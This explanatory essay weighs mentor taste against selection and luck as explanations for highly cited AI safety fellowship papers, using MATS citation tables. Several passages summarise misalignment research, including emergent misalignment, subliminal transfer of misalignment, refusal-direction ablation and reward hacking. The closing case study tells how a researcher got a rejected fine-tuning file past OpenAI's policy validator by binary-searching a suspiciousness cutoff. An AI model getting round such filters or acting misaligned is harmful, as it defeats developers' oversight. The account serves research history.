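# Does mentors' research taste explain the most influential AI safety fellowship results?

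## Fellowships, research taste and the competing explanations

An AI safety fellowship is a funded, full-time placement of a few months in which a newcomer does a research project under an experienced researcher. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including systems that acquire aims their developers never intended. Some of the field's best-known papers came out of fellowships. MATS, a programme with offices in Berkeley and London, says its fellows helped develop research on emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly in unrelated settings. Fellows at the AI company Anthropic worked on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait, such as a liking for owls, to another through training data containing only numbers.

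Papers like these are breakout results, meaning that their influence, measured by citations and follow-up work, is far greater than the typical paper's from the same programme. When several share a mentor, a natural explanation is that the mentor has unusually good judgement about research, which researchers call taste. But well-known mentors may also get the strongest applicants, fellows do most of the daily work, and a few breakout results among hundreds of papers could share a mentor by chance.

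### How a fellowship works

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, has run since late 2021. By September 2026, MATS counted 631 participants and more than 220 papers, with over 19,000 citations in total. According to MATS, the Summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, so a typical mentor takes only one or two people at a time. In 2026 the programme moved to three cohorts a year.

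The basic unit is the stream, which consists of one mentor or a small group of mentors, a research agenda, and the fellows who work on it. Applicants first apply to broad tracks, such as empirical research or policy, and then to as many streams within them as they like. MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. Fellows and mentors therefore choose each other, which matters a good deal when comparing streams.

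The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows normally work 40 hours a week on their project. They can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, so a fellow with a hands-off mentor makes most of the small decisions alone. Research managers, who are MATS staff rather than mentors, also meet most fellows weekly to help with planning and stalled work. According to MATS in January 2026, fellows usually settle the project's scope with their mentor in the early weeks, and mentors vary in how directive they are.

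After the main phase, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. About three quarters continue, and by then MATS expects them to work with high autonomy. The extension accounts for roughly 60% of all fellow time. So even when a paper has a mentor's name on it, most of the work may have been done while the fellow was largely self-directed.

The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Its mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. Astra, which the Berkeley research centre Constellation runs, lasts about five months. In the *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, host organisations pitch projects and fellows settle on one with their mentors. Some mentors work across programmes. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, lists MATS fellows among his mentees and sends prospective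 collaborators to Astra, so his record as a mentor cannot be credited to any single fellowship.

### What researchers mean by taste

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah defines taste narrowly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on. Under this definition, a mentor's taste affects a project near its start, and one can look for it by asking who proposed the question.

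Neel Nanda has mentored about 60 MATS fellows and works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside neural networks. He uses "taste" much more broadly. In the series of posts that opens with *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), he applies it to every point in a project where the right decision is unclear. These include choosing the problem, telling an interesting anomaly from noise, designing an experiment that will separate two hypotheses, knowing when to drop a line of work, and picking out from messy results the one claim that other people will care about.

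Nanda breaks this judgement into four components. Intuition is the quick sense that a direction is promising or a result suspicious. A conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of the domain, which lets a researcher check and sometimes overrule an intuition. In Nanda's area, it includes how transformers work, which techniques exist and what each can reveal. The strategic picture covers what the field needs, what others have tried and what would count as new. Conviction keeps a researcher going through setbacks, but Nanda is somewhat wary of it because people tend to become confident in their intuitions well before those intuitions are any good.

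Nanda says research taste is slow to learn because feedback is scarce, and compares learning it to training a neural network on very little data. A researcher may find out within hours or days that an experiment was badly designed, but learning whether a problem was a good choice can take months or years. Olah likewise notes that if testing an idea takes months, a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. A 12-week fellowship is about long enough for one serious attempt, so a fellow who arrives without good judgement about problems is unlikely to acquire it by trial and error before the project has to succeed. But the fellow can rely on someone else's judgement. Olah suggests writing down a list of ideas and having a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, as a quick substitute for testing them all.

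The choice of definition changes what would count as evidence. A fellow who brought the question might still depend on the mentor's taste in Nanda's sense, if the mentor noticed in week five that a discarded result was the interesting one. Authors sometimes record where an idea came from but seldom record a remark in a weekly meeting, so project histories will tend to understate the role of taste in the broad sense.

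### Four ways a mentor could matter

A mentor can supply the research question, which is the most visible way for their taste to influence the result. Anthropic and Astra build this into their procedures by having mentors or hosts pitch projects.

Fast feedback is less visible. A mentor may tell a fellow in two minutes that an experiment cannot distinguish two explanations, when the fellow would have needed two weeks to discover it. The amount of feedback varies by stream. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda offers each pair of fellows an hour and a half a week.

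Mentors can also stop weak ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of how well AI models judge safety research proposals, notes that some proposals are far more important or tractable than others, and that a poor initial direction wastes time and resources. In a 12-week programme, a fellow who abandons a dead end in week two instead of week six saves a third of the fellowship. Stopped projects rarely leave a public trace, so this effect is hard to measure, and nobody sees when a mentor mistakenly talks a fellow out of a good idea.

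Finally, a mentor's reputation can attract strong applicants, from whom the mentor then picks.

Supplying questions, giving feedback and stopping weak ideas are all mentor effects: they change what a given fellow produces. Reputation works differently. It changes which fellow is in the stream, and if that fellow would have written an equally good paper elsewhere, the mentor has added nothing to it. This is a selection effect. A simple model makes the difference exact. Suppose the logarithm of a paper's citations is

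*y = m + f + e*,

where *m* is what the mentor adds, *f* is what the fellow would contribute under any mentor (the fellow effect), and *e* is luck. The average for a stream is then *m*, plus the average *f* of its fellows, plus the average *e*. As the mentor takes more fellows, luck averages out. The average *f* does not, because a famous mentor can go on attracting strong people every year. A long run of successful fellows is therefore good evidence against pure luck and much weaker evidence that the mentor caused the success. The model is crude, since it leaves out the possibility that a mentor suits some fellows better than others, but it shows where the difficulty lies.

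A large *m* would still not show that mentors' taste explains the results. In a testimonial that MATS publishes, former fellow Dan Valentine credits his mentor Ethan with good advice on direction, access to more models, a larger compute budget and introductions to collaborators. A mentor with ordinary judgement and the same resources could have provided everything except the advice.

### What each explanation predicts

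If mentors' taste explains the results, a mentor's success should recur with new fellows, including those whose earlier records were unremarkable. It should also predate the mentor's fame, when reputation could not yet have improved the applicant pool. Project histories should show that the mentor made the decisions that turned out to matter, and experienced mentors should judge research ideas better than newcomers when neither group knows how the ideas turned out. Data for the first check exist for some mentors. Evans, for example, publishes a list of his papers and a list of 39 mentees going back to 2016, with the year he mentored each, so readers can check whether strong papers continue to appear as the mentees change.

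Selection also predicts that the same streams will succeed repeatedly, so recurrence can't distinguish it from research taste. If selection explains the results, fellows in successful streams should already look stronger when they arrive, and those streams' advantage should shrink or vanish when we compare fellows with similar prior records. The most telling comparison would be between applicants whom a well-known mentor narrowly accepted and those the mentor narrowly rejected who then worked with someone else. Selection predicts that both groups should do about equally well.

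Others give the credit to the fellows. In his note, Olah quotes two researchers who distrust mentors' judgement. The machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy recalls that most of his research errors came from heeding the criticisms of mentors he respected, and that much of his best work began as ideas everyone else dismissed. Sergey Gorbunov, a cryptographer, advises junior researchers to ignore their advisers, saying that advisers have their own agendas. Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's remark but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are not the ones offering advice. The fellowships also look for independence. Astra asks for people who take ownership of ambiguous problems. In *Team Shard*, the page for their MATS stream, Turner and Cloud quote a fellow who learned in the stream to form opinions about alignment and test them. The fellow credits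 the mentors for this independence, so it can be hard to divide the credit between mentors and fellows.

If fellows' initiative drove the key projects, the histories should show fellows bringing the question, or pursuing the crucial anomaly without encouragement. Fellows should also succeed again under new mentors. Those who change mentors are especially informative, because the person stays the same while the supervision changes. Meg Tong, for example, was among Evans's mentees in 2023 and co-wrote *The Reversal Curse*, which showed that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". In the same year, Tong co-wrote a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear, which MATS features among its fellows' research. Its senior author (the supervising author, usually named last) was Ethan Perez. Tong's record fits a strong fellow effect and two good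 mentors equally well. A fellow who succeeded under an obscure mentor after leaving a famous one would be stronger evidence of a fellow effect.

Luck deserves more weight than it usually gets. In *Success and luck in creative careers*, Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019) studied careers in 28 fields of science, film, music and books. They modelled the impact of each work as *S = Q × p*, where *Q* is a stable personal factor and *p* is a new random draw for each work. The two factors add on a logarithmic scale, so they could calculate how much of the variation in impact comes from luck. The share was 51.7% in theoretical computer science and 55.5% in space science and astronomy, and luck varied more than the personal factor in all 28 fields. Their example of a lucky draw is Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca*. His other films had far less impact, and his estimated *Q* is 4.8, compared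 with 1,719 for Christopher Nolan.

If luck explains the breakout results, they should be spread across mentors roughly in proportion to how many papers each has supervised, and a mentor's past hits should be of little use in predicting whether the next project succeeds. Some clustering would still occur by chance. If ten breakout results fell at random among ten equally productive mentors, the chance that at least one mentor would get three or more is about 60%. Three famous papers from one mentor are therefore weak evidence against luck, especially when someone has picked out that mentor after seeing the papers.

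Even a repeated pattern can mislead. Success brings visibility, and visibility brings more success, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) gives an extreme version: if scientists copy many of their citations from other papers' reference lists, a random process could produce authors with many highly cited papers and no special talent. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, offer a way to separate lasting advantage from momentum. They measured the correlation *r(k)* between the impact of two works that lie *k* positions apart in one programmer's career, and fitted

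*r(k) = A + Bρᵏ*.

The constant *A* represents an advantage that never fades, and *Bρᵏ*, with *ρ* below 1, represents a boost that shrinks as the works get further apart. In Ibrahim and Zaki's main analysis, the lasting part accounted for only about a fifth of the persistence. By the same reasoning, a mentor's taste should produce a correlation between projects many years apart, while a temporary run of attention should not. But Ibrahim and Zaki don't interpret even the lasting part as ability, because it would also include the effects of accumulated visibility and position. Lasting fame would therefore look the same as consistently good taste in a mentor's record, unless there is separate evidence about who the fellows were and who made the decisions.

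## Papers and citations counted by mentor

For several past cohorts, MATS lists the papers its fellows worked on and how many citations each has. The 18 papers listed for Summer 2023 had 3,857 citations in total as of about August 2026. There have been roughly three years for these papers to be cited, so the cohort is a good place to look for unusually influential results and their mentors.

The table groups the papers by senior author. On two papers the last author was not a MATS mentor but the next-to-last was, and the table counts those under the mentor.

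| Senior author | Papers | Citations | Share | Most-cited paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | 3 | 1,363 | 35% | *Representation Engineering* (924) |
| Lee Sharkey | 1 | 1,062 | 28% | *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features* (1,062) |
| Owain Evans | 4 | 647 | 17% | *The Reversal Curse* (461) |
| Neel Nanda | 5 | 285 | 7% | *Linear Representations of Sentiment* (149) |
| Ethan Perez | 2 | 270 | 7% | *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* (244) |
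| Jeffrey Ladish | 2 | 208 | 5% | *LoRA Fine-tuning* (173) |
| Joar Skalse | 1 | 22 | 1% | *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (22) |

Papers mentored by Hendrycks, Sharkey and Evans received 80% of the citations, but just four papers received 74%. The sparse autoencoder paper gave a method for breaking a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. *Representation Engineering* collected ways to read and change high-level traits, such as honesty, inside a model. The third is *The Reversal Curse*, and the fourth is *The WMDP Benchmark* (390 citations), which provides a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and a method for removing that knowledge from a model.

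Citations are concentrated among a few mentors mostly because they are concentrated among a few papers. Any mentors who supervised those four papers would top the table. Sharkey ranks second with a single paper, while Nanda has the most papers but only 7% of the citations. The median paper on the list has 56 citations, about a nineteenth as many as the sparse autoencoder paper.

### Who counts as the mentor

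Senior authorship is only a stand-in for mentorship, although studies of mentorship across science often use co-authorship in a similar way. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) name all 15 mentors in MATS's review of that summer. The list includes Hendrycks, Sharkey, Evans, Nanda, Perez and Ladish but not Skalse, so the last row of the table probably belongs to another mentor.

We can know who the mentors were without knowing whom each one mentored. Evans publishes a mentee list that confirms most of the pairings in that stream, with Lukas Berglund, Meg Tong, Max Kaufmann, Asa Cooper Stickland and Alexander Meinke all listed under 2023. It is fairly safe to infer that Sharkey mentored Hoagy Cunningham on the sparse autoencoder paper, because Cunningham is the only one of its five authors whom MATS names as a fellow and Sharkey is the only one who mentored that summer. Even so, Rocket and colleagues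 report that some fellows collaborated across streams and a few switched mentors during the programme.

Hendrycks's papers are harder to credit to the fellows, because they were large collaborations that may well have turned out much the same without them. *Representation Engineering* has 21 authors, and its two fellows, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and Shashwat Goel, are listed tenth and eleventh. *The WMDP Benchmark* has 57 authors, including one fellow according to MATS's listing. The third paper, which tests whether models can follow simple rules, has nine authors, and the fellow is listed fifth.

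The ranking depends heavily on whether such papers count. Keeping only the 14 papers whose first author MATS names as a fellow removes all three of Hendrycks's papers and Perez's paper on debate. Sharkey then has 47% of the remaining 2,250 citations and Evans has 29%, while Hendrycks drops from first place to zero. The narrower count is better for studying what mentors do for fellows, because we can learn very little from a paper with 57 authors about how its senior author supervised one of them.

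### Gaps in the lists

MATS names 26 of the cohort's 60 fellows across the 18 papers. The other 34 have no listed paper, and neither do nine of the 15 mentors: Alex Turner, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Jesse Clifton, Victoria Krakovna, Vivek Hebbar, Janus, Nicholas Kees Dupuis and Claudia Shi. We can't tell from the list whether these mentors' fellows published nothing, wrote blog posts instead, or published papers that MATS left out. Rocket and colleagues also mention a mentor who accepted nobody that summer because no application was good enough.

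These absences could hide a mentor effect. If a mentor's poor judgement made every project in the stream fail, that mentor would not appear in a table of citations. The table would then include only mentors who had some success, so mentors would look more alike than they are.

At least one important paper, the sycophancy paper that Tong wrote with Perez, is missing from the Summer 2023 list. MATS features it on its general research page. It came out in October 2023, and Perez first mentored for MATS that summer. If it has more than 377 citations, adding it would lift Perez above Evans into third place.

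The research page also features a paper that the senior-author rule would assign to the wrong person. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, released in August 2023, introduced a way to change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity. Three fellows worked on it. Turner, a MATS mentor, is the first author, and Monte MacDiarmid is the last.

Comparing citations between fields is risky too, because few people cite theoretical papers. In Summer 2023, MATS supported work on language models and on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. On the list for the following winter, a paper on the mathematics of learning algorithms by Vanessa Kosoy's fellow has three citations, and two theoretical papers with Krakovna as senior author have two each. Part of the apparent difference between mentors therefore comes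 from how many people work in their fields. If choosing a growing field counts as good taste, every mentor who happened to work on language models in 2023 gets some credit for it.

We also can't correct for the papers' ages using the cohort pages alone, because the dates beside the Summer 2023 papers are not publication dates. They all fall between April and August 2026. For example, the sparse autoencoder paper is dated 9 August 2026 on the cohort page but 15 September 2023 on the research page.

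### Clustering by chance

Two of the four most-cited papers have the same senior author, Hendrycks. To see how surprising this would be if mentors made no difference, we can assign the 18 papers at random to the seven senior authors, keeping each author's number of papers the same (5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1).

There are 3,060 ways to choose which four of the 18 places hold the top four papers. We need the number of ways in which all four end up in different piles. To get it, pick any four of the seven piles and multiply their sizes together, then add up the results for all 35 possible picks. The piles of 5, 4, 3 and 2, for instance, contribute 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 ways. The total is 1,119, so the probability that at least two of the top four share a mentor is

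1 − 1,119/3,060 ≈ 0.63.

If papers were assigned to mentors at random, the top papers would cluster under the same mentors at least as much as they do here about 63% of the time. In the narrower set of 14 papers with a fellow as first author, the top four each have a different mentor (Sharkey, Evans, Ladish and Nanda), so there is no clustering to explain. Random assignment would give those four papers four different mentors about a quarter of the time.

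A single cohort is too small to reveal anything but a very large effect, so this result doesn't show that mentors make no difference. If three of the top four papers had shared a mentor, the evidence would still have been borderline, because that happens by chance about 7% of the time. Only all four sharing a mentor, which has a 0.2% probability, would have been clearly surprising. Hendrycks mentored only three papers, so he could not have had all four however good his judgement was.

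Using all 18 papers does not help much. If we take the logarithm of each citation count, so that a few heavily cited papers don't dominate, about 42% of the variation lies between mentors and the rest lies among papers by the same mentor. Assigning the papers to the seven mentors at random would give 6/17, or about 35%, on average.

The geometric mean for Evans's four papers is about 75 citations, slightly below the 82 for the whole list, so by this measure Evans was an ordinary mentor that summer. One of the four papers has 461 citations and another has 11. Comparing averages can miss a mentor who favours risky questions, because such a mentor might have an unremarkable average and still produce more breakout results than anyone else. Testing for that would require many more papers per mentor, since breakout results are rare by definition.

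The papers are also not independent of each other, because some share authors. The same four fellows worked on *The Reversal Curse* and *Taken out of context* (123 citations), which tests whether models can use facts they have only read about in training. Dombrowski and Goel co-wrote Hendrycks's two most-cited papers, and Simon Lermen worked on both of Ladish's. When one team writes two successful papers under one mentor, the second paper is little further evidence that the mentor, rather than the team, explains the success.

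### Whether the same mentors lead again

If some mentors consistently produce better results, the top mentors in one cohort should also do well in later ones. MATS lists 19 papers with 1,238 citations for Winter 2024, and the top mentors are different. Shi Feng leads with 449 citations for one paper, in which the fellow Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that language models recognise their own writing and rate it higher than other text. Stephen Casper's stream has 268 citations for two papers, and Nanda's has 174 for two.

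The change of leaders is weaker evidence against mentor effects than it looks, because the mentors changed too. Hendrycks and Evans did not mentor that winter, and 16 of the mentors were new. Only Sharkey and Nanda are senior authors on both lists, and their order reversed. Sharkey had one paper on each list, with 1,062 citations on the first and 59 on the second, while Nanda's average rose from 57 to 87.

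Two of the top four papers again share a mentor, this time Casper. With 13 streams represented, most by a single paper, this would happen by chance about 28% of the time, and in both cohorts about 18% of the time. Casper's two papers also share three fellows, Aidan Ewart, Aengus Lynch and Phillip Guo, so this is again a successful team that kept the same mentor throughout the cohort.

The senior-author rule clearly fails for a paper on the same list. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (48 citations) describes how a language model internally tracks what it has inferred about the process generating its text. Its last author, Paul Riechers, was the fellow.

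Nanda is well ahead of the other mentors for Summer 2024. Nanda is senior author of at least seven of the papers MATS lists for that cohort, which have 580 citations in total. Of these, 389 are to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They found that erasing one direction in a chat model's internal activity stops it refusing harmful requests, and adding that direction makes it refuse harmless ones.

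From Summer 2023 to Winter 2025, Nanda was senior author of at least 21 papers on four cohort lists. Their median is 34 citations, three have more than 100, and only the refusal paper has more than 150. Someone who supervises that many papers has many chances of a breakout result, so a single one could reflect either improved judgement or the number of attempts. The absence of Nanda's papers from the top four in Summer 2023 is also weak evidence of poor judgement. If papers were assigned to mentors at random, a mentor with five of the 18 would miss the top four 23% of the time.

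Feng's repeat appearance is more interesting because it involves few papers. After the 449-citation paper with Panickssery, Feng was senior author of a Summer 2024 paper with another fellow, Jiaxin Wen. It shows that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing people of wrong answers, and it has 91 citations. A mentor effect would predict two strong papers with different fellows, but Samuel Bowman, a more senior researcher, is also an author of both. Bowman also co-wrote Perez's two Summer 2023 papers and the sycophancy paper, so a count by senior author can miss an adviser who contributes to several streams.

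By contrast, Sharkey's citation counts fell over time. After 1,062 and then 59 citations, Sharkey was senior author of two Summer 2024 papers with 31 citations in total, and of a Winter 2025 paper with four. Some of the drop is because newer papers have had less time to gather citations. But we should also expect a drop whenever we single out a mentor for one exceptional paper. If luck helped produce that paper, the next few will usually be closer to average, even if the mentor's judgement is just as good.

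Looking only at Sharkey's later papers also understates the influence of the first one, which includes a line of work by later MATS fellows. At least eight of the Summer 2024 papers, including several of Nanda's and Sharkey's, have sparse autoencoders in their titles. One stream's breakout result can give another stream questions to work on, so some of the later success credited to Nanda may have started with Cunningham and Sharkey.

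By Winter 2025, Evans is again among the leaders. MATS lists 127 citations for the emergent misalignment paper, which Daniel Tan worked on as a fellow and Evans as senior author. A paper showing that models' written reasoning can misrepresent how they reached an answer has 121. Its last author is Arthur Conmy and its next-to-last is Nanda, who supervised Conmy's early interpretability work on *Copy Suppression* in 2023. Nanda is last author of at least seven other papers from the cohort, with 179 citations in total. Crediting the reasoning paper to Nanda instead of Conmy would raise that total to 300, so the apparent leader depends on the order of two authors' names.

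Recurrence also depends on which mentors MATS invites. For Winter 2025, 87 people applied to mentor and about 40 took part. Rocket and colleagues report that in Summer 2023, MATS considered applicants' research and mentoring experience when choosing mentors, and allocated places for fellows by how much value it expected from each mentor. Mentors with a good record may therefore get more fellows and more chances at a breakout result. Mentors who did badly may not return, which makes it harder to check whether weak results also recur.

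### Evans in three programmes

Evans is the best example of a mentor with repeated results, because they span several years and more than one fellowship. *The Reversal Curse* came from the Summer 2023 cohort of MATS. *Tell Me About Yourself*, on the Summer 2024 list with 45 citations, found that models can describe habits they acquired in training even when the training data never described those habits. Emergent misalignment followed in February 2025. Later that year, *Subliminal Learning* reported work from the Anthropic Fellows Program, with Alex Cloud and Minh Le as joint first authors and Evans as last author.

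The 127 citations for emergent misalignment probably understate its influence. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) published a follow-up in *Nature* in January, and MATS lists it separately without a citation count.

*The Reversal Curse* and Betley, Tan and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment* share only one author, Evans. They appeared less than two years apart, and both were widely noticed. This counts against explanations that credit one exceptional group of fellows. It also makes pure luck less plausible, though there were many attempts. Evans lists 21 papers from 2021 to September 2025, and people remember the ones that succeeded.

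The 2025 results are less independent of each other. Jan Betley and Anna Sztyber-Betley co-wrote *Tell Me About Yourself*, the emergent misalignment paper and *Subliminal Learning*, and Betley is the first author of the first two. According to MATS's *Truthful AI*, Betley spent more than a decade as a software developer, went through Astra and now works as a researcher in Evans's group. By 2025, a fellow who joined Evans also joined an experienced team, so a mentor effect measured from these papers would include the team's contribution.

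The papers also build on one another. *Tell Me About Yourself* includes models trained to write insecure code, the same kind of training that produced emergent misalignment. Cloud and colleagues then showed that a model made misaligned by training on insecure code can pass its misalignment to another model through apparently harmless data. One good choice at the start of a line of research can lead to several results, so three successes in the same line shouldn't count as three separate demonstrations of taste.

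Citation counts can't show who made that first choice, so answering that requires the project histories. There is even some doubt about which senior researcher to credit for *Subliminal Learning*, whose next-to-last author is Samuel Marks of Anthropic.

### Fellows who changed mentors

So far we have followed mentors as their fellows changed. We can also follow fellows as their mentors change, which helps to separate the two effects. For a paper by fellow *i* under mentor *j*, the model from the previous section becomes

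*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *m*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *y* is the logarithm of citations, *f* the fellow effect, *m* the mentor effect and *e* noise.

If every fellow works with only one mentor, we cannot separate *f* from *m*. Suppose all of a mentor's papers do well. We could raise *m* by some amount and lower the *f* of every fellow in the stream by the same amount, and the model would predict exactly the same citations. More papers from the same stream wouldn't help. But if one fellow writes a paper under mentor A and another under mentor B, subtracting the second from the first gives

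*y*ᵢA − *y*ᵢB = (*m*A − *m*B) + (*e*ᵢA − *e*ᵢB).

The fellow effect cancels out, leaving the difference between the mentors plus noise. Similarly, if two fellows each work with both mentors A and B, we can compare the fellows without knowing how good either mentor is.

The MATS lists contain several people who moved. A dash means that MATS gives no citation count for the paper on these lists.

| Fellow | One paper and its senior author | Citations | Another paper and its senior author | Citations |
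|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meg Tong | *The Reversal Curse*, Evans | 461 | Sycophancy, Perez | – |
| Alex Cloud | *Gradient Routing*, Turner | 20 | *Subliminal Learning*, Evans | – |
| Andy Arditi | Refusal, Nanda | 389 | Admitting reward hacking, Julian Michael | 11 |
| Arjun Panickssery | Models favouring their own writing, Feng | 449 | Estimating AI agents' capabilities, Jérémy Scheurer | 4 |
| James Chua | Reducing biased reasoning, Perez | 26 | *Tell Me About Yourself*, Evans | 45 |
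| Cody Rushing | *Copy Suppression*, Nanda | 60 | Controlling AI agents, Buck Shlegeris | 16 |

Of these records, Tong's is the best sign of a fellow effect. But Tomasz Korbak, like Tong, is an author of both *The Reversal Curse* and the sycophancy paper. The sycophancy paper has 19 authors, with Tong second. If we credit Tong for both results, we have the same reason to credit Korbak. The model also has no term for two people who work well together.

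Cloud's record fits a mentor effect better. Under Turner, Cloud was first author of *Gradient Routing*, which has 20 citations. It describes a training method that confines a capability to a chosen part of a network so that developers can later remove it. Cloud then worked with Evans and Marks on *Subliminal Learning*, which became one of the best-known fellowship results. Evans's influence may explain the difference, but so may Cloud's extra experience, Anthropic's resources or a topic that outsiders could appreciate more easily.

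Arditi's case is mixed. Arditi co-wrote the refusal paper with Nanda and also co-wrote *Persona vectors* (2025), on monitoring and controlling character traits in language models. Jack Lindsey is the last author of *Persona vectors* and Evans is the next-to-last, although Evans does not list Arditi as a mentee. Notable papers with different senior researchers suggest that Arditi contributed something to both.

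Yet Arditi also worked on a paper in Winter 2025 about training models to admit in their written reasoning when they are exploiting a flaw in how they are graded. It has 11 citations. Another paper with Nanda, on detecting invented names and citations as a model writes them, has ten. So the same fellow and mentor produced one paper with 389 citations and another with ten. The second is newer, but age probably doesn't explain all of a nearly fortyfold gap. Much of it must come from the topic, the other co-authors or luck, none of which is evidence of either person's general ability.

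Panickssery's record shows an even larger drop. The paper with Feng has 449 citations, and the later one, on methods for estimating how often AI agents succeed at a task, has four. Panickssery was first author of the earlier paper but third of five on the later one, so the two counts do not measure the same contribution. This weakens the drop as evidence for Feng's influence and against a strong fellow effect.

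These cases also show how noisy the comparison is. In Summer 2023, the standard deviation of log citations among papers by the same senior author was about 1.4, or a factor of four. The difference between two such papers has a standard deviation of about 2.0, or a factor of seven. If one mentor doubled a fellow's citations relative to another, we would need about 64 fellows who had written one paper under each mentor to detect the effect 80% of the time with a 5% test. For a tenfold effect, we would need about six. The real numbers may be somewhat lower, because the spread of 1.4 includes differences between fellows, which cancel out when we compare a fellow with themselves.

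The table has far fewer than that. Only two of these fellows share a pair of mentors, Evans and Perez, and one of those fellows, Tong, has no citation count for the second paper.

Even with enough fellows, we would need to know why they changed mentors. A fellow with a successful first paper can join a more sought-after mentor, and by then also has more research experience. Both would make the second mentor look better, although the later paper has had less time to gather citations, which would make that mentor look worse. A fairer comparison would use fellows who changed mentors for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as a mentor suddenly becoming unavailable, but none of the lists record why anyone changed.

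## How emergent misalignment was found

In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley (2025) gives an unusually candid account of who made the decisions. He describes step by step how he came across emergent misalignment and lists the points at which he could have missed it. He thinks the team was very lucky.

Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, by training it further on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that had an undisclosed security flaw. When asked about other things, the model said that AI should enslave humans, and told a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, as were 5.9% of its answers to a larger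 set. GPT-4o without this extra training almost never answered this way.

### From a rejected file to a strange answer

The experiment began as part of another project. By 1 October 2024, the team had submitted *Tell Me About Yourself*, their paper on models' self-knowledge, to the machine-learning conference ICLR. They could have released it soon afterwards, but decided to strengthen it with more experiments. They mainly wanted to use models' self-descriptions to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Betley also had a backlog of failed experiments. One tested whether a model trained to write insecure code can tell people that it does so.

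That experiment had failed before training began. OpenAI lets customers upload files for fine-tuning, and its automatic validator had blocked this one for apparently violating usage policies. Betley deleted examples that looked suspicious, such as those with a variable named "evil_payload", but the validator still rejected the file. He then asked GPT-4o to score each example from 0 to 100 for how suspicious it would look to a layperson, so that he could remove everything above some cut-off. A low cut-off would get the file through but waste data, so he wanted the highest one that would pass. He found it by binary search, trying the middle of the range and then going higher if the file passed or lower if it failed. Each attempt halves the remaining range, so seven are enough for whole-number cut-offs from 0 to 100.

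The team later found that emergent misalignment is very weak with 2,000 examples instead of the 6,000 that remained. Betley thinks they would probably have missed it with a smaller dataset.

Once Betley had a fine-tuned model, he tried out questions on it by hand. It did well on the planned topic. When the researchers asked it to rate the security of its code on a scale of 1 to 100, it answered 15. Betley also asked how aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself much lower than the original model did. Quanta Magazine reports a rating of 40 out of 100. Betley says he doesn't know why he asked, since the experiment was about code.

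He told his wife and co-author, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at Warsaw University of Technology. She suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. They then tried more innocent questions, including one that asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and eventually got a clearly misaligned answer. In Science in Poland's *Advanced AI models can develop hidden 'toxic' behaviour, researcher warns*, Sztyber-Betley recalls that their jaws dropped that evening.

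The version of this question in the published paper gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* tries is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 40% for 10 tries, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100. Betley is certain that he didn't try 100 times. He doesn't remember the original wording, so either the sampling or the phrasing may have been lucky.

### What could have gone differently

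Betley lists seven ways the team could have missed the effect. His account usually makes clear who acted, though he doesn't sort the seven into choices and luck.

| What could have happened instead | What it depended on |
|---|---|
| The team publishes the earlier paper without more experiments | A joint choice, perhaps partly Evans's |
| The team finishes the extra experiments quickly, before Betley returns to insecure code | Betley's priorities and luck |
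| Betley gives up when the validator rejects the file | Betley's choice |
| OpenAI's validator is slightly stricter | Luck |
| Betley doesn't ask the model about its alignment | Betley's choice, for no reason he can recall |
| Sztyber-Betley doesn't suggest checking whether the model is really misaligned | A colleague's choice |
| The model happens to give only harmless answers | Luck |

Only the first row leaves much room for a decision by the mentor, and there Betley writes that "we" decided, without saying who. As the group's director, Evans probably had a say in when to release the paper. But wanting to strengthen a paper on self-knowledge doesn't show that he foresaw emergent misalignment.

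The second row is odd because the delay helped. Betley gave the insecure-code experiment low priority and spent the first month after the deadline on other work. The paper came out more than three months after the deadline, and a more efficient team would have released it before he ran the experiment.

Not every step was necessary. Betley notes that someone else on the team might have asked the model about its alignment, or about humans and AIs. He also thinks the team may have done two things right: they took their confusion seriously when the model gave an answer nobody expected, and he kept cleaning the file until it passed.

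### Who was a fellow

MATS names Daniel Tan as the only fellow on Betley and colleagues' paper. In *How I Made My Career Choices*, Tan mentions taking part in Evans's stream in the seventh MATS cohort, after a bootcamp with Nanda. Betley and colleagues' conference slides list Betley, Tan and Niels Warncke of the Center on Long-Term Risk as equal first authors, so Tan was a major contributor to the paper.

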